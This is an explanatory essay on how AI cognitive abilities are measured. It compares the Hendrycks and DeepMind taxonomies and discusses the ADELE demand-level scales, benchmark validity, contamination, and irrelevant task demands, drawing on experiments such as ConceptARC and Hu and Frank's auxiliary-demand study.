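The DeepMind taxonomy defines a large number of abilities and assigns no task to any of them. In place of tasks, its authors set requirements that any task should meet:

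1. Targeted: the tasks should isolate each faculty, so that a low score points to a specific weakness.
2. Held out: the questions should ideally stay private.
3. Independently verified: an outside party should audit both the tasks and the results.
4. Varied in difficulty for humans: some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and others should test the limits of human ability.
5. Varied in structure and format: each faculty needs several kinds of task, such as multiple choice and open questions, or text and images, because the peculiarities of one format can raise or lower scores.

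Some parts of the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues meet these requirements, and the induction test meets them best. The researchers keep two private sets of Raven's matrices and present each set both as pictures and in words, so a tester can see whether a model has trouble finding the rule or reading the picture. But most other parts with a named dataset use public questions, and the researchers rated both models themselves without reporting an outside audit.

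The second and third requirements belong together because readers can't check private questions themselves. They have to trust an auditor who has seen the task to judge whether it isolates attention or just has confusing instructions. The first and fifth requirements conflict because each new format adds its own demands, so a more varied set of tasks includes more demands unrelated to the faculty. The hope is that these unrelated demands differ from task to task and partly cancel out.

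### What the Kaggle contest produced

Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks useful for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. To get tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, DeepMind and Kaggle ran their contest from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced two prizes of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000, with results due on 1 June. Entrants could use Kaggle's platform to try their tests on a set of leading models.

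In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant who built a test of executive functions says the contest started from a complaint that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE takes a model through three stages with questions from mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measures how accurately the model judges its own confidence, whether the model behaves differently when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. For example, a model might correctly estimate that it has a 30% chance of being right, then answer anyway when it could have abstained.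 A test that only compared stated confidence with accuracy would miss that the model made no use of its estimate.

The design fits the taxonomy well, since Burnell and colleagues also separate monitoring one's own thinking from acting on what one notices. The two researchers ran GAUGE on eight models from four families, but their employer gives no scores and doesn't mention human participants. Without results from people, evaluators can use the test to compare models but can't place a model in the distribution of human scores.

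### Which abilities have a task, and which have none?

In their notes, Hendrycks and colleagues name 13 broad CHC abilities and 46 narrow ones. Alfonso and colleagues count 17 broad and more than 80 narrow abilities in recent versions of the theory. Part of the difference is deliberate, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They don't explain other omissions, such as the lack of a vocabulary test, which psychologists commonly use to measure acquired knowledge. Language models would do well on such a test, so leaving it out probably makes little difference to their ratings.

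All ten abilities in the scheme have at least two different parts, which follows the intent of the two-subtest rule in cross-battery assessment. Some narrow abilities, however, have only one test. Induction, worth 4 points, is tested only with Raven's matrices, and adaptation only with a card-sorting test. Visual reasoning is worth just 2 points but has five named benchmarks, so the amount of evidence behind a rating has little to do with its weight in the total.

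The two schemes cover some abilities very differently:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule behind examples | One kind of puzzle | Part of reasoning |
| Switching when the rule changes | One card-sorting test | Part of executive functions |
| Theory of mind | Two benchmarks | Part of social cognition |
| Judging one's own confidence | Only indirectly, through questions that invite hallucination | Part of metacognition |
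| Ignoring distractions | Only indirectly, for example through the Stroop task | Part of attention |
| Remembering to do something later | Partly, through standing instructions from a user | Part of memory |
| Negotiation | None | Part of social cognition |

The right-hand column has no gaps because an ability can be listed before anyone has a test for it. The taxonomy divides metacognition into ten components, including noticing one's own errors and remembering where a piece of information came from. GAUGE covers confidence and some of the control that should follow from it. To rate a system on the whole faculty, evaluators would still need tests for most of the other components and a sample of people to take them.

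## Can existing machine learning benchmarks stand for human abilities?

Writing a new test for every ability takes a lot of work, and AI researchers already have many benchmarks. An evaluator who uses them in a rating scheme has to decide which abilities each one gives evidence about. The simplest option is to assign a whole benchmark to one ability. Alternatively, judges can mark which of several abilities a benchmark requires, or an evaluator can rate how much of each ability every question requires.

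### Assigning a benchmark to one ability

Hendrycks and colleagues assign whole benchmarks to abilities, such as GSM8K to arithmetic. PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, counts towards common sense, and LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic puzzles, counts towards deduction. VSI-Bench counts towards spatial navigation memory, which is part of working memory. In their example, the system watches a video of a kitchen and has to work out whether the stove would be to the left of, to the right of or behind someone standing at the refrigerator and facing the window.

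Reusing an existing benchmark takes little work, and anyone can rerun a public dataset. But there may be little evidence beyond the benchmark's description that it measures the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, uses the term face validity for a test that looks right at first sight. Content validity is a stricter standard that requires the tasks to represent all the important aspects of what the test should measure.

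PIQA has face validity as a test of common sense, but Hendrycks and colleagues define common sense to also include procedures such as boarding a plane, how long everyday activities take, and basic moral judgment. They add a second dataset for moral judgment but name none for procedures or durations. For deduction, they want tests to cover five kinds of reasoning, including reasoning from "if" and "either-or" statements. One overall LogiQA score doesn't show whether a system can do all five.

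Scores from many models can provide a further check on what benchmarks measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If benchmarks such as MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Psychologists use the same logic when they compare subtests from different batteries.

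For AI systems, a correlation between two benchmarks is weak evidence on its own that they measure the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that many capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computing used in training. A large model therefore tends to beat a small one on most tasks, and two deduction benchmarks would correlate even if they had little in common. An evaluator would also have to show that they correlate more strongly with each other than with, for example, a spelling test.

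Some benchmarks could easily have been assigned to different abilities. The full title of the ReCoRD dataset describes it as a test of "commonsense reading comprehension". In the AGI Score, it counts towards reading but not common sense.

### Marking several abilities for each benchmark

A matrix avoids this forced choice. Each row is a benchmark, each column is an ability, and a judge marks which abilities each benchmark requires.

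In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Songül Tolan and colleagues linked benchmarks to abilities using a list of 14 abilities drawn from human psychology, AI and research on animal minds. They wrote a rubric for deciding which abilities a task needs, then applied it to AI benchmarks and to work tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases. Because both kinds of task use the same list, a researcher can trace a benchmark to an ability and then to the jobs that need it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and builds on it.

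Felten, Raj and Seamans similarly connect AI to jobs, but they start from applications of AI instead of benchmarks. They link these applications to the abilities in O*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation requires.

An invented example shows what a matrix can and can't do for ratings:

| Benchmark | Model's score | Needs logical reasoning? | Needs comprehension? |
|---|---|---|---|
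| Logic puzzles | 80% | Yes | No |
| Story problems | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Reading questions | 90% | No | Yes |

An evaluator who averages the benchmarks marked "yes" gets 70% for logical reasoning and 75% for comprehension. The story problems lower both averages, although the model may have understood every story and failed only at the reasoning. Each yes or no also applies to a whole benchmark, even though its questions may require very different abilities.

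The averages also depend on how hard the benchmarks are. Zhou and colleagues point out that a score of 70% on one set of logical reasoning benchmarks doesn't mean more ability than 50% on another set, which may be harder. A rough matrix may be good enough for studying which jobs AI might affect, but it seems too coarse for rating a system.

### Rating the demands of every question

Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced yes and no with levels, and whole benchmarks with single questions. The method has four steps:

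1. Write a rubric for each of 18 scales. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (the question doesn't need this at all) to 5+ (it needs a very high level), with three example questions per level.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o, read each question together with each rubric and choose a level.
3. Run the system to be rated on all the questions.
4. For each scale, plot how often the system succeeds at each level, and read its ability from the curve.

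Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how long it takes to read and complete), cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong. The group rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

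The same question can be rated at very different levels on different scales. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

Nearly everyone can answer a level 1 question, and the share of people who can answer falls about tenfold with each further level, to about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The group based this pattern partly on education statistics and used it as a rule of thumb for all the rubrics, so the levels are estimates of difficulty for people, not measured success rates.

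*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team fixed the set of abilities in advance, rather than deriving it from scores, because it expects a moderate number of basic capabilities to underlie all cognitive tasks, whether a person, an animal or a machine does them.

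Another, more practical reason is that, according to Zhou and colleagues, factor analyses of language models gave different factors within a few months as the set of models changed. The ability levels they calculate for a model depend only on that model's answers.

The drawback is that the list depends on the researchers' judgment. For example, the scale for learning and abstraction overlaps heavily with the scales for metacognition and logical reasoning. The researchers think the overlaps may come from their choice of benchmarks. That is possible, but testing it would require new questions.

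### Reading an ability level from the curve

Suppose a model gets these results on questions that demand logical reasoning (the numbers are invented):

| Level of demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 98% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |

Success falls from 70% at level 3 to 30% at level 4, so it crosses one half at about 3.5, and that is the model's ability level. For a more exact figure, Zhou and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

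probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))

Here k describes how steeply success falls as the demand rises. When the demand equals the ability, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. With an ability of 3.5 and a k of 1.5, the curve gives 68% at level 3 and 32% at level 4, which is close to the invented results. (The researchers actually compute the ability from the area under the curve, which usually gives the same number.)

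A model with an ability level of 3.5 has an even chance of solving a task at that level, a better chance below it and a worse one above it. It may still fail some tasks below level 3.5.

The advantage over an average score is that the ability level doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. If the invented test has 20 questions at each level, the model scores 60%. If it has 10 questions at each of levels 1 and 2, 20 at level 3, and 30 at each of levels 4 and 5, the same model scores 45%, but its ability level is 3.5 both times.

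Most questions require several abilities at once. Zhou and colleagues calculate success at level 4 of logical reasoning using only questions whose other demands are at level 4 or below. When they measured the natural science knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out at level 4.3, this filter left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. The filter reduces the mixing of abilities but can't remove it. If a question is at level 4 for both reasoning and science knowledge, the model may fail because of the science.

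Guessing can also distort the measurement. If every question has two options, a model that guesses at random is right half the time, so its success rate may not drop below one half at any level.

### How good are the ratings of the questions?

If GPT-4o rated every question one level too high, every ability would also come out one level too high. To check its ratings, Zhou and colleagues had three people independently rate 900 questions, 50 for each of the 18 scales. The raters discussed differences of two levels or more until they agreed, and smaller differences were settled by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues then compared the resulting levels with GPT-4o's.

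The index r_WG measures agreement by comparing the variance of the raters' scores with the variance expected if everyone picked levels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers usually accept values above 0.7. The human raters averaged 0.83 among themselves before their discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the levels the raters then agreed on.

These values sound better than they are, because the index stays high even when raters differ by one level. Random picking from six levels has a variance of about 2.9, while two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so two raters who were one level apart on every question would still get about 0.83. GPT-4o could have scored its 0.86 while being off by one level on most questions, and by the group's rule of thumb one level is a tenfold difference in how many people could answer.

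(One passage in the 2025 paper describes the 0.86 as a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two raters put the questions in the same order. The table of results gives it as r_WG.)

The human raters were also five of the paper's authors, who presumably knew the rubrics better than most people, so ratings from outsiders would be a harder test. *Scales++* (2025) has since reused sixteen of the scales to choose smaller sets of questions that take less computing to run, but GPT-4o did the rating there too.

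### Predicting success on new questions

A stronger argument for the ratings is that they help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success from the 19 numbers attached to each question. They compared it with a program that used a standard numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text.

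| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

(Each figure is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Coin-flipping gives 0.5. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.)

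The demand ratings have the largest advantage on unfamiliar material, where evaluators most need predictions. Training with them takes 4 seconds per model on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned Llama. But their predictions were only slightly better for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, scoring 0.71 on new benchmarks against 0.70 for the fine-tuned Llama.

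These results show that the ratings contain information about what makes questions hard. They are weaker evidence that each scale measures the ability it is named after. The 19 numbers include how unusual, long and guessable a question is, and the researchers expect these to account for much of the predictability. They also found that six of the scales predict nearly as well as the full set. A scheme that reports 18 separate abilities needs evidence that they are distinct, and the ratings could predict well even if the abilities were not.

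### Do benchmarks demand what their names suggest?

Zhou and colleagues use the same ratings to check the benchmarks themselves for two faults. A benchmark lacks specificity if its questions make substantial demands on abilities it isn't meant to measure. It lacks sensitivity if its questions cover only a narrow range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, so it can't distinguish a slightly better system from a slightly worse one.

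They found both faults in well-known benchmarks. One set of questions from civil service exams is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable use of nearly every other ability on the list except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning part of LiveBench has a similar problem. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA are meant to measure reasoning about time, but they test it only over a narrow range of difficulty.

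Most of the 20 benchmarks require neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds, and the researchers had only about 300 questions that test understanding of other minds. They therefore advise caution about one of their more surprising results, that models trained to reason step by step also do better at this.

These findings depend on GPT-4o's ratings. An error of one level could make a narrow benchmark look slightly broader, or a broad one slightly narrower, but it is less likely to explain why a logic test was rated as demanding almost every ability on the list.

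### Leaked questions, wrong answers and easy tests

Even a benchmark with the right content can give a misleading score if a model has trained on its questions. PIQA has been public since 2019, so its questions could have ended up in developers' training data, by accident or on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar or identical to the tests.

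The atypicality scale of Zhou and colleagues is meant to address the possibility that a model has trained on the test questions. It gives a low level to questions that have probably appeared in textbooks or on the internet, and a high level to unusual ones. These levels help explain why a model does better on familiar material. But GPT-4o assigns them from the text of each question, so they can't show whether a particular developer trained on that question. Testing the model on rephrased or newly written questions is still a better check.

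Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A system that solved every problem correctly would score 94% and miss a pass mark of 95%, which is roughly the AGI Score's requirement for arithmetic. A system that scored 98% would have to match the key on at least 40 of the 60 wrong answers. It might have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or it might have seen the key. A higher score near the top of the scale can therefore be a bad sign, and evaluators should check the questions that good systems get "wrong" before they set a high pass mark.

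Scores also depend on the format of the questions. A system that knows 60% of the answers on a test with four options, and guesses the rest, will score about 70%. Benchmark designers can also make a test harder by bundling easy problems together. A system that gets each simple addition right 98% of the time will get ten in a row right only 82% of the time, although ten additions need no more mathematical ability than one. Zhou and colleagues include the scales for guessing and volume to separate these effects from ability.

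Finally, benchmarks saturate, which means the leading systems all score near the maximum and their remaining differences are mostly noise. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales so that researchers can add harder questions later without changing the old ratings. The scales have no upper limit, but Zhou and colleagues say they have very few good questions at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1 got 84% of all the questions right.

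Some models' estimated ability levels were above 5, which is higher than the questions can properly test. To estimate these levels, the researchers assume that success would be zero at level 20 and give that assumed point half the weight in fitting the curve. The exact level of a very strong model therefore depends a good deal on this assumption. The researchers propose extending the scales to level 10, which is probably necessary for any model much stronger than o1.

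### Which of the named benchmarks still separate systems?

The published ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-5 give some idea of which benchmarks in the AGI Score had room left in 2025:

| Benchmark | Part of the AGI Score | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Common sense | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deduction | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| FANToM and ToMBench | Theory of mind | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| VSI-Bench | Visual working memory (one of four parts) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
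| ERQA and ClockBench | Visual reasoning (with three other benchmarks) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| SimpleQA | Avoiding hallucination | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Hendrycks and colleagues award the common sense points only to models that reach a required PIQA score, so even GPT-4, a model from 2023, must have reached it. By then, PIQA could no longer distinguish between leading models in the AGI Score. LogiQA and the two theory of mind benchmarks did distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5.

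The results are less clear for the visual benchmarks. ERQA tests reasoning about physical actions, such as which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, and ClockBench tests reading clock hands. A system must reach 80% on both, and on three other benchmarks, to earn any points for visual reasoning, so GPT-5's zero doesn't show which of the five it failed. VSI-Bench is one part of the visual working memory score, but the ratings give only the total, and GPT-5's single point could have come from another part.

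PIQA, LogiQA and the two theory of mind benchmarks are poor choices for separating the models of late 2026, because GPT-5 already earned full points on them. SimpleQA and the visual benchmarks are better choices, but newer models may have caught up on some of them. Raw scores would help, because models scoring 50% and 75% on ClockBench would both get zero for visual reasoning. Demand levels can't yet help with VSI-Bench, ERQA or ClockBench, because the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues cover only text and these three benchmarks use images or video.

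SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, could also start separating systems for the wrong reason. Hendrycks and colleagues require a hallucination rate below 5% without search tools. If the rate is the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly, a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. An evaluator would also need to report how many questions each system answered correctly to distinguish a careful system from one that never answers.

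## Does a task measure only the ability it is named after?

A test such as SimpleQA can make a system appear to have an ability it lacks. A system can also know an answer but fail because it misreads the question.

An irrelevant demand is anything a task requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a word problem meant to test arithmetic also requires reading English. The psychologist Samuel Messick called the differences in scores caused by such demands "construct-irrelevant variance", where the construct is the ability the tester wants to measure.

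Irrelevant demands differ from difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the difference with an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Presenting the same sums as stories or pictures changes what else the test-taker needs. This may lower scores, or raise them if the stories are about something familiar.

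Psychologists who study executive functions call it the task-impurity problem when scores on a task also depend on abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. People's scores on the Stroop task, for example, also depend on how well they process colours and how fast they speak. According to *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, the problem is unavoidable because an executive function needs something to operate on, such as a response to inhibit. *Unity or Diversity in Executive Functions*, a study of young children, says that no existing task measures one executive function in isolation.

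### Failing for the wrong reason, passing for the wrong reason

Letter counting is a simple case. Hendrycks and colleagues ask how many r's are in "raspberry". A person can look at the word and count three. Before a language model receives the word, software cuts it into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each chunk with a number. "Raspberry" might reach the model as two numbers, one for "rasp" and one for "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled.

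An evaluator can test whether the tokens are the problem by putting spaces between the letters, since each letter then usually gets its own token. If a model fails on "raspberry" but succeeds on the spaced version, it can count and has trouble with spelling. A model can also answer correctly without counting if the answer for that word was in its training data. Testing it on an invented word such as "brarpery" would detect this.

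Hendrycks and colleagues use the question to test whether a system can recognize letters and decode words. GPT-4 got no points, which they attribute to its poor grasp of what is inside a token. The zero seems fair here, because a system that can't tell which letters a word contains lacks the ability being tested, but it would be misleading in a test of counting. Whether a demand is irrelevant therefore depends on which ability the evaluator wants to rate.

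Irrelevant demands can also put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver has to find the pattern. System A reads the picture correctly 70% of the time and finds the pattern 90% of the time. If the two are independent and it needs both, its chance of success is

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

System B reads every picture correctly but finds the pattern only 80% of the time, so it scores 80%. If the pass mark for induction is 80%, B passes and A fails, although A is better at induction.

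### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

Researchers have run an experiment much like this example, using puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, contains simpler puzzles of this kind, grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) reported that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on these puzzles than the text-only version of GPT-4.

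Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three models, both as pictures and as text in which a digit stands for each colour. The models had to produce the new grid and also state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that also fits the examples, or wrong. These are the results when the models could run Python code:

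| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, pictures | Intended rule stated, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy on the text version overestimates how often the models found the intended idea. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and the text version uses digits as labels for the colours. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits and return the second smallest of them. This rule fits the examples and gave the correct answer, but it ignores which colour is in the middle and treats the digits as quantities.

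Accuracy on the pictures instead underestimates the models' ability to find rules, since all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, for instance. o3 got 5.6% of the picture puzzles right without Python and 29.2% with it. The researchers think Python helped because it let the model use image-analysis software. Even o3's 40% for stated rules is probably an underestimate, because the model can't find a rule in a picture it has misread.

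The classification of the rules seems reasonably reliable. When four raters independently classified 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed on about 85% of them on average. A model may not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle, but the answers matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked. Results for single puzzles are less stable. On a subset of 48 puzzles, each model's rule got the same classification in all three runs only a little over half the time, although the overall rates barely changed.

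The comparison with people is weaker. People solved 73% of the puzzles, but they saw pictures, so their score isn't directly comparable with o3's score on text. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 27% of o3's. But the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of the correct human answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People might also use more shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as digits, but nobody has tested this. The three models date from 2025, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current systems.

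### How many correct answers show that a system has the rule?

Another way to catch shortcuts is to test the same rule on more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids. They gave the puzzles as text to a range of models whose weights are public. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Its pass rate would therefore depend heavily on whether a pass required one correct grid per rule or all ten.

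Careless slips can't fully explain the difference. If the model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it must apply some rules much more reliably than others. But ten out of ten is also a strict standard, since a model that had learned every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would meet it in only about 60% of puzzles.

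The new puzzles have irrelevant demands of their own. Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% right in the "count" group, compared with 83% for "center". Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the answer format may partly explain the gap. In the original puzzles, the solver usually shows a count as a separate bar. In the new ones, the solver has to draw coloured bars or stripes over the existing grid, so a model might count correctly but draw them wrong.

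*PotARCin* (2026), by Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell, tests the same rule in five ways, because someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than produce the next grid. For example, a system might also have to define the rule as a program. Using five kinds of question makes it harder to pass with a shortcut, but it also gives a system more chances to fail for irrelevant reasons. The benchmark therefore includes a comparison in which the system gets the same number of questions, all of one kind.

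### Weak models suffer more from awkward questions

If an irrelevant demand lowered every system's score by the same amount, evaluators could still use the scores to compare systems. Hu and Frank tested whether it does, with 13 publicly available language models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They measured four abilities, each in two ways:

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
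|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | Write the missing digits | Choose among given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Continue the passage |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Give the correct sentence a higher probability |

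For the less demanding versions, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigns to different continuations instead of asking it questions. A language model computes these probabilities anyway. A model might give "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", but fail to pick the right sentence when prompted to answer "1" or "2".

For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions in log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p. A model that is right 80% of the time when choosing an answer and 60% when writing one has a gap of ln(4) − ln(1.5), or about 0.98. For word prediction, they compared the log probabilities that the model gave to the correct word.

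The gap was larger for smaller models on number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046). The grammar result is only just significant, and in two of the five model families the grammar gap hardly changed with size. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind on questions with tempting wrong answers, where larger models often did worse because they strongly favoured the tempting answer. They also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and on both tasks the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding version.

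A small model can thus do badly both because it has less of the ability and because it is worse at dealing with the question. Part of the measured progress from one model to the next may be progress in following instructions. This probably matters less for recent models, which developers train heavily to answer questions, than for the models Hu and Frank used, which had no such training. It could still matter when tasks make newer demands, such as operating a computer with a virtual mouse.

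The less demanding version of a task isn't always the better test. A model that only has to choose an answer can guess correctly, and its score depends on how tempting the wrong answers are. Reading a model's probabilities also requires access that many companies don't give outsiders.

### How can an evaluator separate the demands?

A control task shares every demand of the original task except one. For the shape puzzles, the evaluator could show system A the same pictures and ask it only to describe them. If it describes 70% correctly, the evaluator can estimate its induction by dividing its puzzle score of 63% by 70%, which gives 90%.

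This calculation assumes that reading errors and induction errors are independent. If crowded pictures are both harder to read and harder to solve, the errors will tend to fall on the same puzzles. Depending on how much they overlap, a system with A's abilities could score from 60% to 70%, and the estimate could range from 86% to 100%. The calculation also assumes that describing a picture is as hard as reading it while solving the puzzle, which may not be true.

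Control tasks can also expose shortcuts. In a theory of mind question that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Does she know about the mould? The right answer is no, but a system could give that answer just because it has learned that characters in such stories usually don't know. The evaluator could replace the can with a clear bag, with green mould all over the chips, and say that Mary looks at it closely. The right answer is then yes, and a system that relies on the pattern will get it wrong. A system could also fail the original question because it doesn't know that Pringles cans aren't transparent, so another control should test that directly.

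Changing only one detail is hard, however. The new story is also more unusual, and a system may do worse on it for that reason alone. One failed control is therefore weak evidence, so evaluators need many pairs of questions.

Another remedy is to use several tasks with different formats, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. This works only if the tasks don't share demands that are irrelevant to the ability being tested. If system A takes five induction tests that all use the same kind of picture, it will score about 63% on each, so its average will also be about 63%. For the same reason, an evaluator can't remove the effect of tokens by adding more text questions.

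An evaluator can also give the same items in two forms, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with the pictures and verbal descriptions in their induction test. Each form is worth 2 points. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points, but the published table leaves out the score for each form, which would be easy to add. If GPT-5 got both points on the verbal puzzles and none on the pictures, it probably has a problem with perception, but if it got one point on each, the problem could just as well be induction.

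The verbal form removes part of the work of finding the pattern as well as the perception, because whoever writes "two black triangles, then three" has already decided that number, colour and shape matter. The digits in the ConceptARC experiment caused a different problem, because a system could find rules in them that nobody would see in the picture. When a system does much better on one form, the evaluator still has to find out whether that form removed an irrelevant demand or made a shortcut possible.

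### Using statistics to find what the tasks share

Psychologists can also try to remove the effects of the irrelevant demands after testing. They use factor analysis to estimate what scores on several tasks for one ability have in common, called a latent variable. This estimate excludes the effects of the irrelevant demands if those demands differ between tasks.

In the best-known study of this kind, Akira Miyake and colleagues (2000) tested 137 young adults. They used three tasks for each of three executive functions: shifting between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibiting an automatic response, according to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*. *The Lexicon and Morphosyntax of Child Spanish as Predictors of Inhibition* reports that earlier researchers had compared single tasks and typically found low correlations. Low correlations can mean that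 the abilities are separate, or that each task measures too many other things. Using latent variables, Miyake's group found that the three functions were separable but correlated.

They also checked which function predicted scores on more complicated tests. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure adaptation. Shifting predicted how often people stuck to an old rule after it had changed. But an AI system must make fewer than 15 errors of any kind to earn the adaptation point. A system that dropped old rules at once but needed many guesses to find new ones could fail without having any trouble shifting.

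Looking for a common factor across several tasks doesn't always produce a usable measure. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* reports one attempt, using several inhibition tasks, that left 77–95% of the variance unexplained. The tasks may depend too much on other abilities, or there may be no single ability to inhibit responses. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

It is also hard to find enough AI systems to test, because there are few leading systems and many are versions of one another. Control tasks are more practical because they work with a single system.

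### Are pure tasks worth the trouble?

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately combine abilities in some of their tests, to reflect how intelligence works as a whole. They write that abilities are deeply interdependent and that complex tasks rarely use only one. For example, understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and recognizing an object in a picture takes both vision and knowledge.

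This is a reasonable view, especially for someone who wants to use the system. A person who needs help with a diagram doesn't care whether the system misread the labels or misunderstood the relationships. People also use their abilities together, and a system might do well when ten abilities are tested separately but be unable to combine them.

Burnell and colleagues accept part of this argument, since two of their ten faculties combine several others. For the other eight, they still want tasks that isolate a single faculty, because otherwise the developers of a system like A might train it on more patterns when it needs better vision.

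Mixed tasks also cause a problem when a scheme adds up the scores. In the AGI Score, a system has to read images or video to earn the points for the visual half of induction (2), visual working memory (4), and visual processing other than image generation (7). A system can therefore lose 13 points under three headings through poor vision alone, although visual processing officially counts for only 10. The extra weight might be justified because vision is useful for so many things, but it means the abilities aren't weighted equally. A reader of the profile may also mistake one weakness for three.

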